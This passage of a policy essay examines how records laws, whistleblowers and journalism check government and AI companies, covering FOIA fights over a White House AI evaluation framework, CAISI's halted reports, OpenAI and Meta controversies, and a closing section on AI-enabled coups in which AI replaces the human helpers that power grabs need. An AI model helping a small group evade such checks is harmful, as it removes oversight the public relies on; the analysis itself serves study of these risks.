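The government's use of the national security exemption is hard to reconcile with what a White House official reportedly said in August. Asked about the framework, the unnamed official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Protect Democracy reads this as an admission that the framework was not classified. It also points out that President Trump's June order called for a classified process for benchmarking models but did not describe the framework as classified. Yet in October the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

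One possible explanation is that the official was speaking loosely, since the remark does not quite say that the whole document was unclassified. Another is that the framework contains a few classified thresholds. In that case the government should normally release the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any of it for release.

Officials may also have classified the framework after the request arrived. President Obama's 2009 order on classification permits this if a senior official takes part in or directs the decision for each document. The order forbids classifying documents to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. A judge could therefore reasonably ask who classified the framework and when. The order's three levels of secrecy refer to "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage". The phrase "grave damage" matches none of them,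 but this may just be careless drafting.

The White House also briefed companies on the framework on 4 August. Those present included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The document could still have been classified, because some of their employees may have had security clearances. Axios later reported that the companies were essentially relying on memory, which suggests that officials tightly controlled the text. They might have done so because it was classified, or because it was unclassified but they did not want it to leak.

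The August remark has limited value as legal evidence because courts generally treat secret information as public only if the government has officially disclosed it, and an anonymous comment to a reporter does not count. Public statements by named officials can have more effect. In 2014 an appeals court ordered the release of much of a secret Justice Department memo on the drone killing of an American citizen, partly because senior officials had publicly described its legal reasoning.

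The other exemptions look like weaker grounds for withholding the framework itself. Exemption 5 mainly protects advice that officials receive before a decision, so it poorly fits rules they have adopted. Officials can also forfeit its protection by sharing a document with companies that have their own interests at stake. The privilege for presidential communications can extend to final decisions, but in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified Obama directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated well beyond the president's close advisers.

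For Exemption 3, the government relies on a 2015 law that protects information companies share about cyber threats. A framework written by officials does not obviously qualify. But the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, and judges are most reluctant to overrule it on classification, so Protect Democracy could have the better argument on Exemptions 3 and 5 and still not get the document.

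### The end of CAISI's public reports

Much of what the public used to learn about AI testing came from reports that CAISI published without a records request. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out Trump's new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. His office is the lead defendant in Protect Democracy's suit.

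The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

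There are security reasons to withhold some test results. An attacker could learn from a detailed report which model is best at finding weaknesses in a power grid's software, and which prompts get around that model's safeguards. But CAISI could publish a general finding without those details, or wait until the developer has fixed the problem. Halting all public reports also withholds findings that would help people protect themselves.

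Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a similar argument in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported giving the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in testing but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He noted that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The letter shows that a member of the president's party was willing to object openly, but more than four months later CAISI was still not publishing.

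FOIA is a poor substitute for regular publication. It requires agencies to post certain records, such as final rulings and staff manuals, but not the results of every test. CAISI had been publishing its evaluations largely by choice, so officials could end the practice by ordering it to stop. A researcher can still request each report, but she has to know or guess that it exists and may receive it long after people have moved on to another model.

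The administration's decision to give the NSA more of the testing work makes FOIA requests even harder. A 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold almost any information about its activities, and courts accept it as a basis for withholding records under Exemption 3.

Moving work within the White House can have a similar effect. FOIA covers the cyber director's office and the science office, but not the president's immediate staff or units that only advise him. In a 2025 case about the unit behind Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, the government argued that FOIA no longer applied once the unit left the White House budget office and began reporting to the president's chief of staff, according to a report quoted by FOIA Advisor (2025). A judge thought the law probably still applied because the unit had substantial power of its own. If the government's argument succeeded, a president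 could limit which AI records the public can request by moving the work to officials FOIA doesn't cover.

### Secret incident reports in California

States are now collecting information about AI accidents that federal agencies don't have. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California's constitution required legislators to justify the exemption, and they said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The emergency services office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, so the information can reach officials with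 the power to act. But voters and reporters will see only an anonymised yearly summary, so they will find it hard to tell whether officials ignored repeated warnings about one company.

Confidential reporting has a good record in aviation. Since the 1970s, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent accounts of their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes identifying details before using them. People report more when they don't expect punishment. But when an airliner crashes, an independent board investigates and publishes a detailed report that names the airline and the manufacturer. California has adopted confidential reporting for AI without an equivalent public investigation, and the federal government has no such board for AI either. After the Hugging Face break-in, the public depended on OpenAI, and on evaluators OpenAI had invited, to publish their own analyses.

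### Delays under both parties

Figures from the Department of Justice show that the records system was falling behind long before Trump's second term. The first three rows below cover the last full fiscal years under Obama, in Trump's first term and under Biden. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, so Biden was president for its first three and a half months.

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Backlog at year end | Full-time staff | Average days for a simple request |
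|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 788,769 | 115,080 | 4,262 | 28 |
| 2020 | 790,688 | 141,762 | 5,559 | 30 |
| 2024 | 1,501,432 | 267,056 | 5,628 | 44 |
| 2025 | 1,707,197 | 339,671 | 4,823 | 49 |

The backlog counts requests that have passed their legal deadline. It grew by 27% in fiscal 2025, but it had grown by 33% the year before, when Biden was president and agencies were adding staff. It has grown over the long term mainly because requests have more than doubled since 2020. The backlog was equal to about 18% of new requests in 2020 and rose only to 20% in 2025.

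In 2025, FOIA staffing fell sharply while demand was still rising. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from OGIS, the office that mediates disputes between requesters and agencies, reports that many experienced FOIA staff left the government. The Commerce Department lost about a quarter of its FOIA staff, and its backlog rose by 40%. The Treasury lost 39% but kept its backlog level. At the Defense Department, the backlog rose by 42% although staffing hardly changed, so job cuts do not fully explain the growth in backlogs.

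The overall performance of the freedom-of-information system is a poor guide to how it handles AI records. The Department of Homeland Security receives 60% of all requests, many of them from people seeking immigration files. When agencies assessed records against the exemptions in 2025, they released at least part of what people wanted in 94% of cases. Most of the exemptions they cited were for privacy, while the national security exemption accounted for about 0.2% and the business exemption for 0.7%. Protect Democracy's requests fall in a small and unusually difficult category.

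Partial releases can also hide a great deal. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* reports that the share of requests granted in full fell from 38% in 2010 to 16% in fiscal 2024. Presidents of both parties held office during that decline.

There is some evidence of political interference as well as neglect, but it is thin. Blutstein (2025), in *FOIA News*, noted that the administration removed the director of the Justice Department's office for FOIA policy in March 2025. Staff cuts across many agencies look more like a general reduction in government than an attempt to suppress particular records. The cuts still help whichever party is in office, because the delays they cause protect officials until a story no longer matters.

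Delay may be the most serious problem for the press. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the media lawyer Adam Marshall writes that simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days. The department had lost more than half its FOIA staff in a year. Marshall says many reporters have given up on using the law for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. Some agencies are trying AI tools to process requests faster.

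### Whether records laws change what officials do

The best American evidence that records laws can reduce misconduct comes from the states. In *Sunshine as Disinfectant* (2014), the economists Adriana Cordis and Patrick Warren compared corruption convictions of state and local officials before and after states replaced weak records laws with strong ones. Conviction numbers are hard to interpret because a stronger law might catch more corrupt officials and also deter others.

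Cordis and Warren separated these effects by looking at timing. Convictions roughly doubled after a state strengthened its law, presumably because old crimes were easier to detect. They then declined over the following years, consistent with officials committing about 20% fewer corrupt acts. Convictions of federal officials, who were not covered by the state laws, showed no similar change, which makes it less likely that prosecutors had become more active.

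Evidence from other countries is mixed. Samia Costa's *Do Freedom of Information Laws Decrease Corruption?* (2013) found that perceived corruption tended to rise after countries adopted such laws. The laws may have made people more aware of existing corruption, so perceptions are a poor measure of whether officials behaved better.

In a field experiment in Delhi, Leonid Peisakhin and Paul Pinto randomly assigned slum residents applying for ration cards to one of four groups. One group filed a records request about the delay to their application, one paid a bribe, one had a letter of support from a local organisation, and one just applied. The records request worked almost as well as the bribe, and much better than the letter or an ordinary application. Under Indian law, an official who ignored a request risked a personal fine.

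These results give only limited support to the idea that FOIA can uphold AI safety norms. Corruption is a crime, so prosecutors can act on what a records request uncovers, but they usually cannot prosecute a developer for skipping a voluntary test or an official for failing to ask about it. Cordis and Warren also found larger effects where media coverage was more intense and where the law imposed strong penalties on officials who broke it. However, officials who delay a federal FOIA request rarely face any personal penalty.

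### Criticisms of the request system

David Pozen of Columbia Law School argues in *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act* (2017) that the law favours people with money and lawyers because requesters and agencies fight over documents one at a time. He also argues that it targets the wrong institutions, since the burden falls mainly on agencies that regulate business or provide services, while security agencies can rely on broad exemptions and private companies do not have to answer requests. Pozen would put more effort into publishing information routinely and into other forms of oversight.

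His criticism applies well to AI. A requester might get a memo from the Commerce Department, is much less likely to get one from the NSA, and has no right to one from OpenAI. If Congress gave a civilian AI regulator more staff and power, the regulator would also receive more requests, including many from the companies it oversaw.

Businesses already use FOIA heavily. Law professor Margaret Kwoka found in *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) that commercial requesters made about three quarters of the requests to the Food and Drug Administration. Many wanted information about competitors or data they could resell. An AI developer would have an obvious reason to ask CAISI for a competitor's test results. This strengthens the case for Exemption 4 but does not justify hiding how officials choose which companies' models to delay.

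A defender of FOIA can answer Pozen that an adversarial law is most useful when officials do not want to publish. The administration ended CAISI's routine reports with one instruction, but it had to account for the framework before a judge. Seth Kreimer, a law professor who studied FOIA's role in the war on terrorism, argued that requests work best alongside leaks, internal watchdogs and journalism. Requesters often need a leak to know which document to ask for, and official records can then confirm the leak. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained more than 100,000 pages about the treatment of prisoners this way after years of litigation.

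### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Freedom of Information Act also sets a deadline of 20 working days, but a requester can complain to an independent Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure without a lawsuit. For many exemptions, including the one for commercial interests, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the harm. In 2025 *New Scientist* used the law to obtain the technology secretary's conversations with ChatGPT. The War Horse is suing the Pentagon for similar records. The British act does not cover the country's intelligence agencies at all.

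The European Union's rules cover documents that its institutions receive from companies as well as documents they write. In 2020 the EU's highest court upheld the release of clinical trial reports that drug companies had sent to the European medicines regulator. It refused to presume that such reports were confidential, so a company had to explain specifically how disclosure would harm it. This is nearly the opposite of the rule in *Argus Leader*. If courts treated AI test results the same way, Europeans could learn more about an American model than Americans could. But the AI Act has its own confidentiality rules, which developers would use to argue for a different result.

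### Whether Congress could repeal FOIA

David Ardia, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, has asked whether Congress could repeal FOIA. It probably could. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the Supreme Court wrote that the Constitution does not guarantee access to all the information that records laws provide. The public has a constitutional right to attend most criminal trials, but courts have not recognised a similar general right to see agency files. A party that controlled Congress and the White House could therefore abolish FOIA with an ordinary statute, or add an exemption for everything about frontier AI.

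Freedom-of-information law's strongest protection against repeal is that both parties want it when they are out of power, and their allies use it even when they are in power. In February 2026 the conservative group America First Legal (2026) sued the cyber director's office over an unanswered request about Biden-era policy, seven months before Protect Democracy sued the same office. Congress passed the 2016 amendments without a recorded vote in either chamber. Vermeule's account of conventions predicts this kind of mutual restraint between parties that expect to alternate in office.

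The parties' mutual interest in freedom-of-information law does more to prevent its repeal than to keep it working well. Repeal would be public, and opponents could campaign against it, but few voters will notice if an agency does not replace a departing FOIA officer. A party that wants to keep its dealings with AI companies secret until after the next election may be able to do so just by answering requests slowly.

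## Investigative journalism and the insiders it relies on

A reporter with a good source does not have to wait for an agency to answer a records request. But a story restrains an AI company or an official only when someone with more direct power than the reporter reacts to it.

### From a source to a reaction

The usual source is a current or former employee who has seen something outsiders can't. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern in which a company sets up a safety team, executives lose interest in it, and frustrated staff go to a reporter or publish an open letter. The reporter checks the account against documents or other witnesses and asks the company to respond. After publication, staff may demand changes, customers may leave, legislators may open an inquiry, and lawyers may use the story in court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's suit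 to freeze frontier development relies on the New York Times, the BBC and ABC News for several incidents in its opening paragraph.

Research on corporate fraud also suggests that insiders matter. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 cases at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13%, and the main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 7%. Reporters often learn of a fraud from employees, so the first two groups overlap in practice.

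Verification can fail even when the basic facts are fairly clear. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said it still had research leaders for each risk, all under its head of safety. Readers had to decide for themselves whether moving a team's work to other teams counts as disbanding it.

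### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars.

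Sam Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then obtained company documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other executives had signed some containing the threat. Staff questioned the executives at a company meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

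The reversal excluded agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Quartz, and ordinary confidentiality duties remained. In June, current and former employees of several AI companies asked for a "right to warn" the public. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

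Even so, the change probably made later criticism easier. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known, according to Fortune (2025). Under the old terms, a former employee who had signed would have risked losing a lot of money by making that accusation.

OpenAI's staff had unusually strong reasons to react because the policy threatened their own money, and the company could fix the problem cheaply. A story about a skipped safety test might offend employees' principles without affecting their finances, and fixing that problem could delay a profitable model.

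### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also let a chatbot help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

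Meta confirmed the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about the passages on romance with children, removed them, calling them mistakes that contradicted its policies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation the day after publication, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies later that month. Meta then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to provide information about their chatbots.

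Meta told Reuters that it had not revised some of the other passages in question, and it declined to share the updated document, so outsiders could not check the new rules as they had checked the old ones. Hawley and others introduced bills, but Congress did not pass a law in response.

### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI employees had discussed her ChatGPT account months earlier, after an automated system flagged conversations about gun violence. People familiar with the matter said about a dozen employees knew about the conversations and some wanted to contact the police. The Decoder's summary of the story says management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral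 to the police.

OpenAI had already contacted Canadian police after the shooting, so the story mainly informed the public and politicians. Canada's AI minister summoned the company's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened regulation if it didn't change (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy promised the ministers a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, as the killer had done by opening a second account (O'Leary, 2026).

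O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would now refer the original account to the police. But the company had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", before the Journal's report, so the report cannot have caused that change. The report probably did cause the specific promises to Canada, which OpenAI described as responses to the ministers' requests.

Publicity did not make OpenAI hand over everything. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported in September that the province still could not get the conversations when it sued the company in California. By then the case had moved from journalists to the courts, which can compel disclosure.

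Exposure can also push a company towards the wrong remedy. Geist argues for more transparency about how chatbot companies handle dangerous users, and against simply expecting them to report more conversations to the police. A company under public criticism may choose to report too many users, because a wrongly reported user attracts much less attention than a massacre.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

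All three stories depended on employees, so a developer that frightens its staff can prevent such reporting. The Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

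OpenAI said the safety team members it dismissed had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking to The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. The letter said Balesni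 had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break an information rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people its managers find annoying. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the specific violations were and how OpenAI treated similar ones by other staff. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of these details private, but without them other employees have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

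The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict outside evaluators. The worst of those fears did not come true, because in November the company named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. However, the programme was narrower than the one Altman had promised. The effect on employees' willingness to talk is harder to measure, because nobody can count the stories that sources withheld.

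### Which disclosures the law protects

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report to officials. California's SB 53 protects safety employees who report concerns if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Developers may not use contracts to prevent protected reports, so an agreement as broad as OpenAI's old one would now be partly unlawful in California.

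| Disclosure | Protection |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells California's attorney general about a catastrophic danger | SB 53 |
| The same tester tells a newspaper | None under SB 53 |
| The same tester tells METR | None under SB 53, which does not list outside evaluators |
| An engineer outside the safety staff reports suspected lawbreaking to the state | California's general whistleblower law |
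| The same engineer reports a dangerous but lawful practice | Usually none |
| A CAISI employee gives a reporter unclassified evidence of a serious public danger | Federal law, unless a statute forbids the disclosure |

SB 53 also excludes contractors, who do much of the testing and data work for AI companies. Federal securities law protects some reports of fraud against investors, and SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency. Neither helps much with a danger that a company has honestly disclosed to its shareholders. Congress has not passed the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

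Government employees have more legal protection for speaking to the press, but that protection depends on officials to enforce it. In early 2025 President Trump fired the head of the office that investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. That May the Supreme Court let him keep two other officials out of office, one of whom sat on the board that hears whistleblowers' appeals.

European law leaves more room for public disclosure. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act, or when the public faces imminent danger.

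There is a reasonable case for sending insiders to officials first. A regulator can keep a dangerous technical detail secret, while a leaked description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The argument is weaker when the regulator answers to the people whose conduct is in question. A CAISI tester who thought the White House was favouring a political ally would have little reason to report only to the White House.

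### Evidence that publicity deters misconduct

The best-known evidence on companies comes from newspaper closures. In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter studied facilities owned by listed American companies. After a facility's local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15% compared with facilities elsewhere.

Newspapers often close in places whose economies are declining, and that decline might itself lead companies to neglect safety. Heese and his co-authors tested for this and found that local economic conditions did not explain the result. But they could count only violations that regulators caught, so if newspapers also help regulators find violations, the true increase in misconduct after a closure may be larger than the study measured.

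Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) offers more direct evidence of deterrence. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Employers just above and just below the cutoff were probably similar, so Johnson could compare compliance at other workplaces around each group. One press release improved compliance at those workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

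Both studies concern breaches of law, for which a regulator can impose a fine. A developer that skips a voluntary test risks only embarrassment, unless an attorney general can show deception. Frontier developers are also few, and one scandal may not deter the others if they think they are in a race. Still, Johnson's result suggests that when CAISI paused public reporting, it gave up an inexpensive way to influence developers it had not tested.

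### Government pressure on the press

In February 2025 the White House excluded the Associated Press from small presidential events because it kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico". In April Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, ordered officials to restore its access. In June the D.C. Circuit let the White House exclude AP from spaces such as the Oval Office while the appeal continued. Judges Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas formed the majority, and they later upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

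The Pentagon went further that autumn with rules that let officials treat reporters as security risks for seeking information it had not approved for release. Almost every major outlet, including Fox News, gave up its press badges in October 2025 rather than accept the rules. The New York Times sued, and in March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman held that key parts of the policy violated the Constitution. The Pentagon responded by closing the reporters' workspace and requiring escorts. In April Friedman found that the Pentagon had not complied with his order.

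Losing a press badge makes reporting harder, but it didn't stop reporters from covering the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February, since sources can talk outside the building. Leak investigations are more dangerous because they frighten sources. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a Biden-era policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from demanding journalists' records. In January 2026, FBI agents investigating a contractor searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covered the federal workforce, and took her phone and computers. In February a magistrate judge refused to let the government search the devices and said the court would review them itself. The ruling limited the damage, but sources had already learned that agents might seize a reporter's phone.

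Broadcasters are exposed in another way because their stations need federal licences. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended his programme for several days. Newspapers, wire services and websites don't need licences, and they published all three of the AI investigations described above.

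President Trump has also sued news organisations. Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million in July 2025 to settle a case that many lawyers considered weak, while it was waiting for the government to approve a merger. The Wall Street Journal fought Trump's $10 billion defamation suit, and in April 2026 a judge dismissed it but let him file an amended version. To win a defamation suit, a public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. This gives newspapers that can afford lawyers a strong defence, but an owner with a merger or government contract at stake may settle anyway.

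The courts have therefore usually protected the press, at least at the trial level. But most of this pressure did not depend on the government winning in court, because a search, a lawsuit or a hint about a licence can discourage sources and owners before a judge rules.

### Lost revenue and new sponsors

The press would be weaker than it was even without pressure from officials. Northwestern University's 2025 survey of local news found more than 130 newspaper closures in a year. In February 2026 the Washington Post laid off about a third of its staff. AI investigations are expensive because they need reporters who understand the technology, patient work with nervous sources, and lawyers.

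AI companies now supply some of the money that newsrooms lack. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024 that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media announced its own deal with OpenAI a week after Piper's second story. Reuters licensed its news to Meta ten months before exposing Meta's chatbot rules.

These cases are good evidence that a licence does not automatically silence a newsroom. The Journal revealed the Tumbler Ridge discussions and the October dismissals while OpenAI was paying the paper's owner. However, readers cannot see which investigations editors declined to begin, and an outlet may become more cautious as the payments become a larger share of its income.

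Philanthropists also pay for AI reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and publishes Transformer, which has reported critically on the administration's control of AI. The centre's funders have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. According to the centre, donors have no say over its journalism. Donors can still influence which subjects get reporters, and a politician who dislikes a story can cite the funding to discredit it. The best protection is to publish the documents behind a story, because readers can then judge the evidence without trusting the funder.

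### Whether constitutional law assumes a stronger press

American law gives reporters broad freedom to publish information but much less help in obtaining it. Koningisor and Lidsky (2024), in *First Amendment Disequilibrium*, argue that the Supreme Court settled on this balance when the press was richer and the executive more constrained. The Court refused in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A year later, in *Branzburg v. Hayes*, Justice White wrote for a five-to-four majority that the press was "far from helpless to protect itself" and that reporters had no constitutional right to withhold confidential sources from a grand jury.

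The Court in *Branzburg* assumed that newspapers had the money, influence and public trust to fight back, and that officials would restrain themselves, partly because the Justice Department had adopted voluntary guidelines on subpoenas to journalists. Koningisor and Lidsky think neither assumption still holds, because newsrooms have shrunk, public trust has fallen and many internal checks on secrecy have weakened. The Justice Department's 2025 repeal of its protections supports their doubts about official restraint, because it showed how easily an administration can withdraw a safeguard that the Court had treated as a reason not to create a right.

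Newsletters and nonprofits now do some of the work of investigative journalists. Obsolete, a one-person newsletter, broke the news that OpenAI's head of catastrophic risk had stepped down. In 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs compiled "The OpenAI Files", which Nolan (2025) describes as drawing on legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in.

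Insiders can also go public without a reporter. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he posted his resignation letter on X. It drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The New York City Council then invited him to testify.

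Lidsky anticipated this reply in the interview *Lidsky and Koningisor on First Amendment Disequilibrium* (Gluck, Lidsky and colleagues, 2024), where she welcomed the new outlets but called their work piecemeal. Large newsrooms used to keep reporters in one place for years, where they built expertise and sources. She is right about state capitals, where new AI laws will succeed or fail with little press attention. Her argument applies less well to AI companies, because there are few of them and many national reporters and specialists watch them closely.

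The substitutes also depend on the older press, whose reporting the watchdogs used. METR needs the companies' permission to get inside information. Coxon's letter warned about the future, and readers could assess it without checking a confidential document. A claim that a company had hidden a test result would need someone to verify it and a lawyer to defend it, and a newspaper is still much better equipped than the substitutes to provide both.

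### When one party's voters disbelieve the outlet

Gallup found in September 2025 that only 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. The figure was 51% among Democrats and 8% among Republicans. Answers depend on how the question is worded, though. When the Pew Research Center asked that year about information from national news organisations, 44% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats had at least some trust in it.

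The experiments on party loyalty suggested that people lower their opinion of their own party mainly when an outlet friendly to that party reports its wrongdoing. A Republican president might therefore survive a well-documented story about political favouritism in the review of AI models, even if Democrats were furious.

People can still learn from news outlets they distrust, however. In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. After a month, these viewers knew more about the subjects CNN had covered and had changed some of their opinions, compared with viewers who kept their usual habits. Most of the effect faded after the payments stopped and they went back to Fox. Few people will change channels for long without being paid, so when partisans disbelieve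 a story, someone on their own side still has to repeat it.

AI companies have not had that kind of partisan protection so far. Fox News carried the Journal's findings about Tumbler Ridge, a Republican senator opened the inquiry into Meta, and most of the state attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans. Warnings about more distant dangers have had a more mixed reception. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, called comments by Anthropic's chief executive "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). But he was attacking a forecast, and a company's internal documents would be harder for a politician to dismiss.

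Republican politicians are less free to take up stories about the government's own use of AI than stories about AI companies. They can criticise OpenAI without attacking the president, but they take a personal risk if they repeat a story about the White House. Senator Budd's request that CAISI resume publishing shows that some will still object in mild terms. For a more damaging story, a source may do best to give the documents to outlets that each party trusts.

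## Whether powerful AI weakens or strengthens these checks

Reporters depend on insiders who talk, and judges depend on officials who carry out their rulings. If AI systems replaced those insiders and officials, the press and the courts could lose much of their power even if no party attacked them. AI could also make it much easier to find out what a government is doing. Which effect is larger depends on how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, and what its developers train it to refuse.

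### Why abuse of power has needed helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how powerful AI could weaken these checks. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. Most of its reasoning also applies to lesser abuses, such as an agency's refusal to obey a judge.

The argument begins with the observation that even dictators need other people to carry the weapons, run the ministries and keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. History supports this claim well.

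Some of those people refuse to help, or tell outsiders what is going on. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire the Watergate prosecutor, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later analysis from Forethought, the research group where Hadshar works, adds the example of several South Korean military commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. But refusal is an unreliable check. Nixon found a third official willing to fire the prosecutor, and the earlier refusals mattered mainly because they helped turn Congress and the public against him.

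The next claim, that AI could replace these people, is a forecast. Davidson and colleagues say this would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It would have to outperform top experts at planning, hacking and public administration, and control robots that could replace soldiers. They expect the largest AI company to have about 10^23 computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, which is a guess, that company could run the equivalent of anywhere from a million to ten billion human workers.

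The US government is adopting AI while cutting its expert staff, though no government has yet replaced a whole agency with AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". The inventory does not show how many employees any of these systems replaced. Officials are also losing protection for reasons other than AI. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, so presidents can now dismiss more of the agency leaders who might refuse their demands.

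If AI replaced most officials, journalists would lose sources and courts would lose the people who carry out their rulings. But the replacement would have to be thorough in the particular office that breaks the law, because a single remaining employee could still leak.

### Loyalty and access

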